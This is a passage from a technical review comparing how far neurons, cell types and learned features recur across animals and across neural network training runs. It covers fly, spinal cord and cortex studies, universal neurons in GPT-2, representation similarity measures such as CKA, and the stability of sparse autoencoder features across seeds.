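The statistical approach can also explain features of the anatomy. In *Optimal Degrees of Synaptic Connectivity* (2017), Litwin-Kumar, Harris and colleagues calculated how many inputs each cell should receive for the population to represent odours in the most varied way. Their answer was close to the number anatomists had counted in flies.

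Later work found that the inputs are not completely random. In *Structured sampling of olfactory input by the fly mushroom body*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2022) examined many more cells, using an electron-microscope map of one fly's brain. Projection neurons that respond mainly to food odours converged on the same Kenyon cells more often than chance would predict. The axons of these projection neurons tend to branch near one another, so a Kenyon cell that reaches one is likely to reach others. In simulations, the real wiring distinguished odours less well than random wiring did, except when the signals came only through these food-related neurons. A statistical explanation still works, but it needs different probabilities for different inputs.

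The mushroom body is strong evidence that researchers can explain a circuit without matching each of its cells, but weaker evidence that they could do so without identified neurons entirely. The projection neurons, dopamine neurons and output neurons all belong to types found in every fly, and the explanation depends on knowing what these types do.

### Cell types in the spinal cord and cortex

In vertebrates, researchers often study types of neuron instead of the single cells they would study in a slug. Circuits in a mouse's spinal cord make its legs move rhythmically. *Circuits controlling vertebrate locomotion* (Goulding, 2009) presents these circuits as a manageable way to study how moderately complex groups of neurons produce particular behaviours.

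The neurons fall into classes that form from different groups of cells in the embryo and switch on different genes. Researchers can genetically alter a mouse so that every neuron that switches on one of these genes also makes a fluorescent protein, which makes the class visible, or a toxin, which removes it. They can then repeat the experiment on the same class in other mice without knowing whether any individual neuron has a counterpart from one mouse to the next.

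Grillner describes how removing whole classes of neurons helped to explain how muscles that bend a limb alternate with muscles that straighten it. Two classes of inhibitory neuron, V1 and V2b, silence one group of muscles while the other is active. When researchers remove both classes, the two groups contract at the same time. The test resembles Getting's in *Tritonia*, except that it acts on a whole class at once.

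An explanation based on classes of neurons can miss differences between neurons in the same class. Neurons of another class, V0, connect the left and right sides of the spinal cord. Talpalar, Bouvier and colleagues (2013), in *Dual-mode operation of neuronal networks involved in left-right alternation*, found that mice without any V0 neurons hop, moving their left and right legs together. V0 contains both inhibitory and excitatory neurons. Removing only the inhibitory ones disrupted left-right alternation at low speeds, and removing only the excitatory ones disrupted it at high speeds.

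Hoyle doubted that the members of a vertebrate group are equivalent, and experiments that remove a whole class of neurons do not fully settle the question. They show what the class contributes, but its members could still do different things.

Classes that correspond to what neurons do are harder to find in much of the cortex. The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* describes an analysis by Lorenzo Posani and colleagues of recordings from 43 regions of the mouse cortex. The mice turned a wheel to centre an image on a screen for a reward. If the neurons in a region had specialised functions, their responses should have fallen into distinct groups. They did so only in the primary sensory areas. Elsewhere, most neurons responded to a mixture of things. Groups did appear when the team compared regions, so a neuron's location still gives some information about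 what it does.

Earlier studies had reported cortical neurons with much more specific roles. Liam Paninski, a member of the team, thinks this is partly because experimenters who lower a single electrode into the brain can overlook quieter neurons that respond to many things. The team also suggests that mixed responses are useful because other neurons can read out many different functions from a population that combines its inputs in many ways, and the animal does not have to relearn everything when the task changes. Kenyon cells have a similar advantage.

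The mice performed only one task, and neurons that look unspecialised in it might divide more clearly in a more natural situation. Researchers can still sort cortical neurons into types by genes or shape, but the result implies that when they find the same type in another mouse, they may not be able to predict what the cell will respond to.

### Similar activity without matching cells

Another approach is to compare whole populations of neurons. For *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour*, Safaie, Chang and colleagues (2023) recorded from the motor cortex of monkeys and mice as they reached. The team could not match one monkey's neurons to another's, and recorded a different number in each.

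They first reduced each recording to a few patterns that accounted for most of the activity. Let $X$ be a table for one animal, with a row for each moment of the movement and a column for each pattern, and let $Y$ be the same kind of table for another animal. Canonical correlation analysis finds the weights $a$ and $b$ that make

$$\operatorname{corr}(Xa,\,Yb)$$

as large as possible, then looks for further pairs of weights in the same way. In effect, it rotates and stretches the two sets of patterns until they match as closely as they can. The method does not need matching neurons, but it does need matching rows, so both animals must make comparable movements.

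After this alignment, neural activity was very similar across animals of the same species. A decoder (a program that infers movement from neural activity) trained on one animal could predict the movements of another. The similarity was also present while monkeys were planning a movement, before they began it, so it cannot come only from signals that the moving arm sends back to the brain.

In tests with artificial networks, Safaie and colleagues found that similar behaviour was necessary for similar neural activity but did not guarantee it. They suggest that animals doing the same thing have similar activity because evolution and development constrain the brains of a species to work in similar ways.

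This is a real regularity across animals whose neurons cannot be matched, but it is less useful for prediction than an identified neuron. To apply Safaie and colleagues' decoder to a new monkey, one must first record from that monkey to work out the alignment. The result also does not show which neurons or connections produce the shared patterns.

Animals can also perform a task equally well by different mechanisms. In *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024) played a series of sound pulses to rats. Each pulse came from the left or right and was high or low in pitch. On some trials the rats had to judge which side had more pulses, and on others which pitch was more common, so they had to add up one kind of evidence and ignore the other.

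The team showed mathematically how a network could do this. Let the vector $i$ be the immediate effect of a pulse on the neurons, and let $s$ describe how much each part of that effect contributes to the eventual decision. The pulse's total influence is $s \cdot i$. If 1 marks the trials where the pulse matters and 2 those where it does not, the difference in influence is

$$s_1\cdot i_1 - s_2\cdot i_2 = \bar{s}\cdot(i_1-i_2) + (s_1-s_2)\cdot\bar{i},$$

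where $\bar{s}$ and $\bar{i}$ are averages over the two kinds of trial. The first term is a change in the input that reaches the network, and the second is a change in how the network processes it. The change in input can itself take two forms. It may act directly on the pattern of activity that stores the evidence, or it may act on other patterns and reach the store gradually. Any network to which the theory applies must use one of these three mechanisms or a mixture of them.

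The mechanisms lead to different behaviour at the end of a trial. If the rule changes the evidence store directly, it affects the last pulse as much as the earlier ones. With the other two mechanisms, the difference between relevant and irrelevant pulses takes time to develop, so the last pulses have nearly the same influence either way. Pagan and colleagues found that the rats differed in this, although they all performed well. Recordings from their frontal cortex differed as the theory predicted, which makes it unlikely that the variation in behaviour was just noise.

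An average over these rats could describe a mixture of mechanisms that no single rat uses, just as averaging several working neurons can produce one that does not work. Pagan and colleagues could still explain the whole group, because their theory sets out the possible mechanisms and measurements of each rat show which mixture it uses. They did this by matching the roles that patterns of activity play in the decision, without having to match individual neurons.

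The two studies are compatible. Reaching is a natural movement that a species may have evolved to control in a particular way, whereas the rats learned an artificial rule, and different rats may have learned different solutions. The methods also differ in what they can detect. Pagan and colleagues measured responses to a brief input, which could differ between two animals even if their overall activity during a movement were similar.

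### What the comparisons cannot separate

None of these cases isolates the effect of having identified neurons. The animals compared also differ in the number and size of their neurons, as *Tritonia* and the guinea pig do, and researchers have mostly tested the animals with identified neurons on simpler behaviours. *A small systems approach to motor pattern generation* attributes slow progress on mammalian circuits to the large number of neurons and the complexity of their networks, without mentioning whether the cells are identifiable. Bullock pointed out that small neurons are harder to find again from one animal to the next, so some animals may seem to lack identified neurons only because their cells are difficult to record.

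The worm provides a limited test. It has very few neurons and researchers can identify them all, but the cells are tiny and hard to record from electrically. Researchers know the worm's wiring far better than that of the slug *Tritonia*, yet they explained the slug's swim in terms of the electrical properties of single cells decades before anyone could measure signals across the worm's head. The slug's large cells were probably a separate advantage for researchers. The mushroom body provides a different test, because researchers can compare matched and unmatched neurons within one fly.

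Close relatives might provide a better comparison than a slug and a mouse, because their body plans and behaviour are more alike. By Bullock's account, leeches have many identified neurons, but earthworms seem to have few apart from their giant fibres. Land and pond snails have them, while prosobranchs, another large group of snails, apparently do not. Researchers could compare how well they can explain crawling in a leech and in an earthworm. But Bullock considered the evidence on earthworms and prosobranchs inadequate, and an earthworm may have more identifiable neurons than anyone has found.

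## Matching neurons and activation spaces across training runs

Artificial networks allow a cleaner comparison than animals do, because two training runs can differ only in their random seed. In language models, researchers have found close matches across seeds for only a few percent of neurons, although whole layers often look much more similar.

### Why a unit's number means nothing in another run

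Suppose a network takes a single number $x$ and has three hidden units:

$$a_1=\max(0,x),\quad a_2=\max(0,-x),\quad a_3=\max(0,x-1).$$

The network's output is $2a_1+3a_2-a_3$. When $x=2$, the activations are 2, 0 and 1, and the output is $4+0-1=3$. Moving the third unit to the front, along with its incoming and outgoing weights, changes the activations to 1, 2 and 0, but the output is still $-1+4+0=3$. The two versions give the same output for every $x$ because the order of the terms doesn't affect their sum.

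Three units have $3\times2\times1=6$ equivalent orderings, and $n$ units have $n!$. Random starting weights make every ordering equally likely, so the unit that is first in one run could just as easily be third in the next.

### Rotation in the residual stream

Language models such as GPT-2 are transformers. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a transformer keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads the list, calculates something and adds the result back. Let $h$ be the list and $W$ the weights through which a layer reads it. If $R$ is a rotation, which turns the space without changing lengths or angles, then

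$$(hR)(R^{\top}W)=hW.$$

One can therefore rotate the whole stream and adjust the weights that read from it and write to it so that every layer gets the same input as before.

Hidden units can't be rotated this way, because each applies a nonlinear function to its own input. If two units receive 1 and −1, the function $\max(0,\cdot)$ turns these into 1 and 0. Rotating the inputs clockwise by 45 degrees first gives 0 and $-\sqrt2$, which the function turns into 0 and 0. No later rotation can recover the 1. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, describe reordering for hidden units and rotation for the residual stream.

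Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested the second case by applying random rotations to a trained model with 200 million weights. Its performance hardly changed, and differences between random seeds were much larger. Yet in a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the stream's 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values. If training had treated all directions alike, these values would have been spread across many coordinates. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the training algorithm, Adam, was the cause, because it scales the update to each weight separately. A follow-up on a smaller model, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation, since no coordinates stood out when the model was trained with a simpler algorithm.

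Many current models also multiply each coordinate by its own learned factor. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, points out that these models can be fully rotated only after the factors are folded into the neighbouring weights. Without that step, only reordering coordinates and changing their signs are safe in the common design Sweeney studied. Coordinate 17 in one model could therefore correspond to minus coordinate 203 in another. When Sweeney scrambled models in this way, a matching method that ignored signs recovered about half the pairs, and one that allowed for them recovered all. Separately trained models were much harder to match. Only 0.5 to 3.1 percent of their coordinates had partners that stayed the same across different sets of prompts.

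Researchers who overlook these freedoms will think two networks differ more than they do. Averaging the weights of two separately trained networks usually produces a bad network, much as averaging the conductances of working neurons can produce a neuron that fires wrongly. After Theus and colleagues aligned pairs of GPT-2 models by reordering and rotation, they could move in a straight line from one set of weights to the other with little loss of performance along the way. Reordering alone was often not enough. One of their methods adjusts the alignment to keep performance high, so the result shows that the models can be made compatible, but not that each unit has a true counterpart.

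### Finding the best match

To match units, researchers show two networks the same inputs, record every unit's activity and correlate each unit in one network with each unit in the other. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) did this with four image-recognition networks trained from different seeds. The networks were almost equally accurate, at 58.65 to 58.84 percent.

Many units in the first layer had nearly perfect partners, but 17 percent had none with a correlation above 0.5. In the next four layers, the share without such a partner was 37, 63, 92 and 75 percent.

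Some of these failures may arise because networks divide the same work differently among their units. If one network uses six units to represent faces and another uses five, a one-to-one matching leaves one unit unmatched. Li and colleagues therefore tried to predict each unit from a weighted sum of units in the other network. About five units were enough for a reasonable prediction in the first layer, and two or three in the second. They concluded that networks learn the same small subspaces (sets of directions) but use different units to span them. Their results support this conclusion well only for the first two layers. In the deeper layers, predictions were poor even when they used every unit in the other network, and Li and colleagues did not know why.

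A correlation of 0.5 is also hard to interpret by itself, because the best of thousands of candidates will often correlate fairly well by chance. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, dealt with this by subtracting a baseline. For unit $i$ in one model, they calculated the excess correlation

$$\varrho_i=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(\max_{j}\rho_{i,j}^{m}-\max_{j}\bar\rho_{i,j}^{m}\right),$$

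where $m$ runs over four other models. The first term in the brackets is the correlation with the best-matching unit in model $m$. The second is the best correlation after a random rotation, approximately, of each layer of $m$.

Rotation replaces each unit with a random mixture of the units in its layer. This preserves the layer's information but removes any special role its individual units had. If a unit's best matches average 0.80 and its baseline averages 0.25, the excess is 0.55. A baseline of 0.40 would reduce the excess to 0.40, because almost any mixture would then provide much of the match.

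### Universal neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues applied this test to five versions of GPT-2 Medium, using 100 million tokens of text. They compared each of the 98,304 units in one version with every unit in the other four, which required about 39 billion correlations. Only 1,253 units, or about 1.3 percent, had an excess correlation above 0.5. The share was similar in Pythia-160M but reached 4.16 percent in GPT-2 Small. Larger models may have fewer such units, though three models are too few to tell.

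Gurnee and colleagues call the units that passed the 0.5 cut-off universal neurons, though they acknowledge that they have no principled reason for choosing that value. Most of these neurons were easy to interpret. The most common kind responds to a single word or part of a word. Others respond to a comma in the previous token, to plurals, to medical text or to a token's position in the passage. For 18 of the 26 letters, a universal neuron responded most strongly to the letter by itself and less strongly to tokens beginning with it.

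In some ways these units resemble identified neurons. A unit with a good match in one model usually had good matches in all four, and matching units tended to lie at similar depths. But many universal neurons had near-duplicates in their own model, so they are often more like members of a cell type than like an individual identified neuron such as C2 in *Tritonia*.

As with B11 and PRN in the pond snail, matching units by a property is not evidence for that property, but here the weights provide a separate check. Gurnee and colleagues used each unit's outgoing weights to calculate how it affects the model's choice of next token. Some units raise the probability of a related set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and others lower it. In all five versions, units that raise probabilities become more common from about halfway through the network, and units that lower them become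 more common at the very end. A researcher could expect this pattern in a sixth version without matching any units, just as one can predict how many of a fly's Kenyon cells will respond to an odour without knowing which ones.

The models may share more than 1.3 percent of what they have learned, because the test can miss a shared feature if a network spreads it across many units. Gurnee and colleagues take their result as evidence that single units are the wrong parts for explaining most of what a network does.

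### When universal neurons arise and what removing them does

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed such units through training. They used 5 million tokens to examine five versions of GPT-2 Small a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through.

| Stage of training | Units with an excess above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
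| Half | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| Three quarters | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Most universal neurons had therefore appeared by the first measurement, although the study can't show how much earlier they arose. The share depends far more on the cut-off than on the stage of training, and lowering the cut-off from 0.6 to 0.4 multiplies the share by almost five. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 4.16 percent that Gurnee and colleagues found, because Nandan and colleagues compared the reference model with one other model at a time instead of averaging over four.

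Over 80 percent of the universal neurons at one stage were still universal at the next. In the last two layers the figure was above 90 percent, while the middle layers were less stable.

Nandan and colleagues then set the output of the universal neurons to zero. This changed the model's predictions substantially, especially when the neurons were in the first layer, whereas zeroing non-universal neurons had little effect. They conclude that universal neurons are core components of what the model has learned.

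The comparison is less convincing than it looks. Nandan and colleagues describe removing all the non-universal units, about 94 percent of the total, and it is hard to believe that this would barely affect a model. If they removed only a sample, they don't give its size. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons tend to have large weights, so removing them might do more damage even if no other model had similar neurons. A better control would be to remove an equal number of non-universal units with equally large weights.

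### Comparing whole activation spaces

Researchers can also compare layers without matching any units. They show both networks the same $n$ inputs and ask whether inputs that are similar in one network are similar in the other. Let $x_i$ be the first network's activations for input $i$, after subtracting the average over all inputs, and let $y_i$ be the second network's. Two tables of similarities follow:

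$$K_{ij}=x_i\cdot x_j,\qquad L_{ij}=y_i\cdot y_j.$$

A popular measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the tables. Its simplest version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}.$$

The score is 1 if the tables are proportional. Rotating a network's activations or reordering its units does not change the score, because both preserve lengths and angles and so leave every $x_i\cdot x_j$ unchanged. This makes CKA convenient for comparing seeds, but the score does not show which unit does what.

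Another measure compares only each input's nearest neighbours. For every input, one lists the $k$ most similar inputs in each network and calculates the share that appears on both lists. Two networks can score perfectly even if the distances to those neighbours differ.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) used the nearest-neighbour measure to support their proposal that networks trained on different data, for different purposes and even on different kinds of input are converging on the same statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, with pictures and text as shadows of one world. Huh and colleagues suggest three causes: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions.

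Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on more tasks were more alike. Huh and colleagues also gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and their captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely the similarities between its representations of the captions matched the similarities between the vision models' representations of the pictures.

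The highest score in the comparison of pictures and text was only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether this counts as strong or weak alignment. With ten neighbours and 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions, two unrelated models would score

$$\frac{10}{1023}\approx 0.01$$

on average. A score of 0.16 means that the models share between one and two of an input's ten nearest neighbours. That is much more than chance, but a long way from a common representation.

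The hypothesis applies across network designs and types of data, so it covers more cases than a comparison of seeds. But it is a weaker claim about each pair of networks than strong universality, because it requires only that the two arrange inputs in similar ways.

### Tests and criticisms of convergence

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that model size alone can raise similarity scores. When a layer has many units relative to the number of inputs, CKA is well above zero even for random, unrelated activations. Deeper models also tend to score higher, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, so more layers give more chances of a high score.

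To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions 200 times and repeated the whole comparison each time, including the search for the best layers. They counted only similarity that exceeded nearly all of the shuffled scores. The correction lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for the nearest-neighbour measure stayed near 0.85.

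Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis, in which networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them. They may slightly overstate the result when they describe the trend in CKA as largely gone, since a correlation of 0.45 is not negligible, but the contrast between the two measures is clear.

The reason for the contrast is less clear. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that the measures differ in two ways. CKA covers all the inputs and depends on the sizes of similarities, while the nearest-neighbour measure is local and depends only on which inputs are closest. The models' agreement might therefore be limited to each input's nearest neighbours, or it might extend to more distant inputs but only in the order of their similarities, not the sizes.

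Some similarity comes from a network's design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a study of language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, reports an average CKA of 0.864 for untrained models and 0.612 for trained ones. It concludes that training makes representations less alike, and that the similarity that remains comes from shared design and data. The first conclusion follows from the scores, but the second doesn't, because a single score can't show why networks are alike. Untrained networks may be alike because they all pass on the input with little change, and trained ones because they have learned some of the same things.

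Researchers still disagree about how much has been established. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what networks converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the apparent alignment may be spurious correlation. The corrected nearest-neighbour results make it unlikely that all of the alignment is spurious.

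### Whether two seeds differ only by a rotation

Two training runs of the same design should be more alike than a vision model and a language model. In the May preprint *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) argues that the two runs compute the same function in residual streams that differ by a random rotation.

McCann studied a transformer with 104,448 weights that checks whether brackets match, and nine seeds of Pythia-70m, a language model with about 71 million weights. The main test used a sparse autoencoder trained on the residual stream of one seed to reconstruct that of another. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one no better than always guessing the average scores 0. Before any alignment, scores inside the networks were mostly below zero. McCann then used one batch of inputs to find the rotation that best aligned the two streams. This rotation raised scores to between 0.85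 and 0.99 in Pythia and to about 0.98 in the bracket model.

The rotations looked random. A random rotation of Pythia's 512-dimensional stream has an expected distance of $\sqrt{2\times512}=32.00$ from the identity, and McCann measured an average of 31.99. So the directions in one seed can't be predicted from those in another, and a researcher has to record from both models before transferring anything between them. Safaie and colleagues' decoder likewise needed recordings from a new monkey before it could be used on that monkey.

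*From Plato to Aristotle* describes a theoretical result that gives some reason to expect this agreement. It concerns deep linear networks, which are simplified networks without nonlinear functions. Most of the best solutions to their task differ from one another by more than a rotation, but a model of the usual training procedure tends to reach solutions that differ only by a rotation. If this carries over to transformers, networks trained from different seeds are alike because of the training procedure as well as the task.

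But McCann's reconstruction scores are weaker evidence than they seem. As a control, McCann gave the bracket model's autoencoder random noise with the same average and the same spread in every direction as real activations. The noise scored 0.94 to 0.98, almost as high as the rotated activations. A high score may therefore show only that the two streams have a similar average and spread once a rotation has aligned them.

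More demanding tests gave weaker agreement. If two seeds had the same features up to a rotation, rotating one to match the other should make each feature respond to the same inputs in both. In Pythia, this rotation raised the average correlation between responses from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer. In the bracket model, McCann also disabled ten components one at a time and measured how much each mattered. These measurements had a correlation of only 0.52 to 0.69 between seeds, even though the seeds shared input and output weights and McCann had aligned them as closely as possible.

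McCann attributes most of the difference between seeds to rotation but acknowledges that rotation doesn't explain all of it. The remainder matters for explaining a circuit because it includes how much each part contributes. Both models are also very small, and McCann leaves models with more than 10 billion weights to future work.

### Similar spaces, different circuits

Two tiny networks show how similar activations can come from different circuits. Each receives two inputs, $A$ and $B$, which are either 0 or 1, and must output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The first network calculates

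$$\max(0,A+B)-2\max(0,A+B-1),$$

and the second calculates

$$\max(0,A-B)+\max(0,B-A).$$

| $A$, $B$ | Hidden units in network 1 | Hidden units in network 2 | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The first network adds its inputs and corrects the total when both are 1. The second has one detector for when $A$ alone is 1 and another for when $B$ alone is 1. If their outputs fed into a larger network, CKA between those outputs would be exactly 1. But removing the second hidden unit would make the first network wrong only when both inputs are 1, and the second network wrong only when $B$ alone is 1.

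Comparing the hidden layers would reveal the difference between these two networks, but a study that reported only the best-matching pair of layers would give them a perfect score. In a large network, even comparing the right layers could miss a small circuit, because CKA depends mostly on the directions in which activity varies most.

The stricter test that *Zoom In* proposed, which also requires matching weights, would tell the two networks apart. *The Concept of Representation in ML* similarly argues, on philosophical grounds, that one has to know how a representation works within the whole system. *Convergence Without Understanding* shows why this matters in practice. The similarity between its language models was concentrated in the layers that process the input, before the models settled on an answer. It was also greatest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed, so it can't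 have come from a shared circuit for solving them.

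## Whether sparse autoencoder features recur across seeds

Researchers can use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to compare networks by their features instead of their units. Each SAE has its own random seed, so a mismatch may come from the networks or from the SAEs. To help separate these causes, researchers can train several SAEs on one fixed model, which tests the method much as staining the same brain twice would test a stain. They can also compare features from separately trained models, as they would compare two brains.

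SAEs trained on the same model from different seeds share from 30 to over 90 percent of their features, depending mainly on the size and type of SAE. The evidence from separately trained models is harder to interpret, partly because few studies measure both how much features differ between SAE seeds and how much they differ between models.

### How SAEs find features and how researchers match them

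An SAE has an encoder, which calculates feature strengths $f$ from a model's activations $x$, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activations from them:

$$f=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}f+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each row of the encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines when one feature fires, and the matching column of the decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. Types of SAE differ in how they keep most of $f$ at zero. The original type applies ReLU, which sets negative strengths to zero, and penalises the sum of the rest. A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ largest strengths for each input.

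The order of the features is arbitrary, as it is for hidden units. To match them, researchers usually calculate the cosine of the angle between two decoder directions, $d_i$ from one SAE and $d'_j$ from the other, and require

$$\cos(d_i,d'_j)=\frac{d_i\cdot d'_j}{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert d'_j\rVert}\ge 0.7.$$

A cosine of at least 0.7, meaning an angle of up to about 46 degrees, is very unlikely to arise by chance in a space of 768 dimensions, the size of GPT-2 Small's residual stream. In that space, the closest of 16,384 random directions to a given one would typically have a cosine of only about 0.14.

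### Several SAEs on one model

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their starting weights differed. They matched the two SAEs' features one-to-one to give the highest average cosine similarity between decoder directions, then did the same for encoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

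Only 42 percent of the features passed. For SAEs with 131,072 features on Llama 3 8B, a larger language model, the figure was 30 percent. Most features had either a close counterpart or a nearly unrelated one. In one nearly unrelated pair, a feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its assigned partner responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE might never have found the first feature, even though it was easy to interpret.

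Paulo and Belrose conclude that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a useful way to divide up activations, rather than a complete list of the features a model uses. The results show that one SAE's list is incomplete, but they don't rule out that a true list exists, because two incomplete samples from the same list would also overlap only partly.

A further experiment with nine SAEs rules out the simplest version of that explanation. If every feature had the same 42 percent chance of appearing in each new SAE, the chance of its being absent from all eight others would be

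$$0.58^8\approx 0.013.$$

So about 1 percent of features should have appeared in only one SAE, but about 35 percent did. Either some features are much harder to find than others, or SAEs divide parts of the activation space in different ways.

### Stable and unstable features

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2 to measure how often each feature recurs. Each SAE had 16,384 features, and the SAEs again differed only in their starting weights. For each feature in one SAE, they calculated the share of the other 95 SAEs that had any decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's own.

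On average, about three quarters of the features in one SAE had a match in another SAE. About 52 percent of features were stable, which Gerasimov and colleagues define as recurring in at least 95 percent of the other SAEs. About 10 percent were unstable, recurring in at most 5 percent.

These shares depended on the type of SAE. The table includes JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate firing threshold for each feature. Explained variance is the fraction of variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

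| Type of SAE | Features active at once | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

ReLU SAEs had the most stable features but reproduced the activations less accurately. Paulo and Belrose also found that ReLU SAEs agreed better across seeds, and cite earlier work in which small ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 shared over 90 percent of their features. But equally accurate SAEs can differ in stability. The JumpReLU SAE with 93 active features was as accurate as the TopK SAE with 80, and had a third as many unstable features.

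As the TopK SAEs' training data grew from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell and then levelled off at about 8 percent.

Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one. They used this ratio to make the comparison fair, because stable features fired on 0.44 percent of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18 percent. This comparison is better controlled than the GPT-2 experiment on universal neurons.

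Unstable features also tended to respond to the surface form of text. Automatically generated explanations mentioned substrings for 39 percent of unstable features and 11 percent of stable ones. They mentioned phrases for 4 percent of unstable features and 32 percent of stable ones. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable from the explanations alone with 88 percent accuracy.

As a control, the team trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the features were stable, although automatic explanations of them could still score well. An explanation that sounds convincing is therefore weak evidence that another SAE would find the same feature.

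### Different features in the same subspace

An unstable feature might be noise, or it might belong to one of several equally good ways to divide up the same region of activation space. To see how the second case can arise, suppose one SAE has three features whose directions are unit vectors in a plane, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Another SAE has the same three vectors rotated by 60 degrees, to 60, 180 and 300 degrees.

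Both sets span the whole plane. But each vector in the first set is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbours in the second, and

$$\cos 60^\circ=0.5.$$

At a threshold of 0.7, none of the features match.

Either set can represent any point in the plane using positive amounts of at most two vectors. For instance, the vector at 0 degrees is the sum of those at 60 and 300 degrees. If the model's activations lay mostly along the first three directions, the first set would be better, because it would need one feature where the second needs two. If the activations were spread evenly around the plane, neither set would have an advantage, and the seed could determine which one the SAE learned.

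GPT-2's unstable features seem to behave partly like this. Gerasimov and colleagues found that they occupy fewer effective dimensions than the stable ones, about 59 to 65 percent of the space compared with 80 percent. The main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features also approximated those in other SAEs well. A classifier trained to recognise one SAE's unstable features by their directions worked almost as well on another SAE.

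Sixty percent of GPT-2's space is still more than 450 dimensions, far more than the two of a plane. A random subspace of that size would capture about 60 percent of the variation in an unrelated, evenly spread set of directions, so overlap alone would be weak evidence. The classifier is more persuasive because it shows that unstable features lie in recognisably similar places from seed to seed.

Gerasimov and colleagues also tested the idea on artificial data made from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had unrelated directions, and the other 20 were crowded into one plane. SAEs found the 80 almost every time, but features from the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. Crowding is therefore enough to cause instability, though they acknowledge that it may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

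### Larger dictionaries and smaller training sets

Two papers from October 2026 examine how recurrence depends on dictionary size and training data. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs on a Gemini embedding model, which turns a whole text into one list of numbers. For each of three dictionary sizes, they trained a second SAE from a new seed and matched as many features as possible one-to-one between the two SAEs, requiring a decoder cosine of at least 0.7.

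| Features in each SAE | Matched across seeds | Share matched | Unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 | 91.8% | 42 |
| 4,096 | 3,564 | 87.0% | 532 |
| 32,768 | 17,856 | 54.5% | 14,912 |

The share of features that matched fell sharply as the SAEs got larger, but the number of matched features grew 38-fold. SAE size may not be the only cause of the fall, because the largest SAEs used 64 features at a time and the others used 32.

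Peng and colleagues propose that each activation is a sum of a few features from a fixed set, which they call atomic features. If so, an SAE too small to hold the whole set should learn the most common ones first, and a larger SAE should keep these and add rarer ones. In the Gemini model, 72.6 percent of the features in a 4,096-feature SAE had matches in all five larger SAEs.

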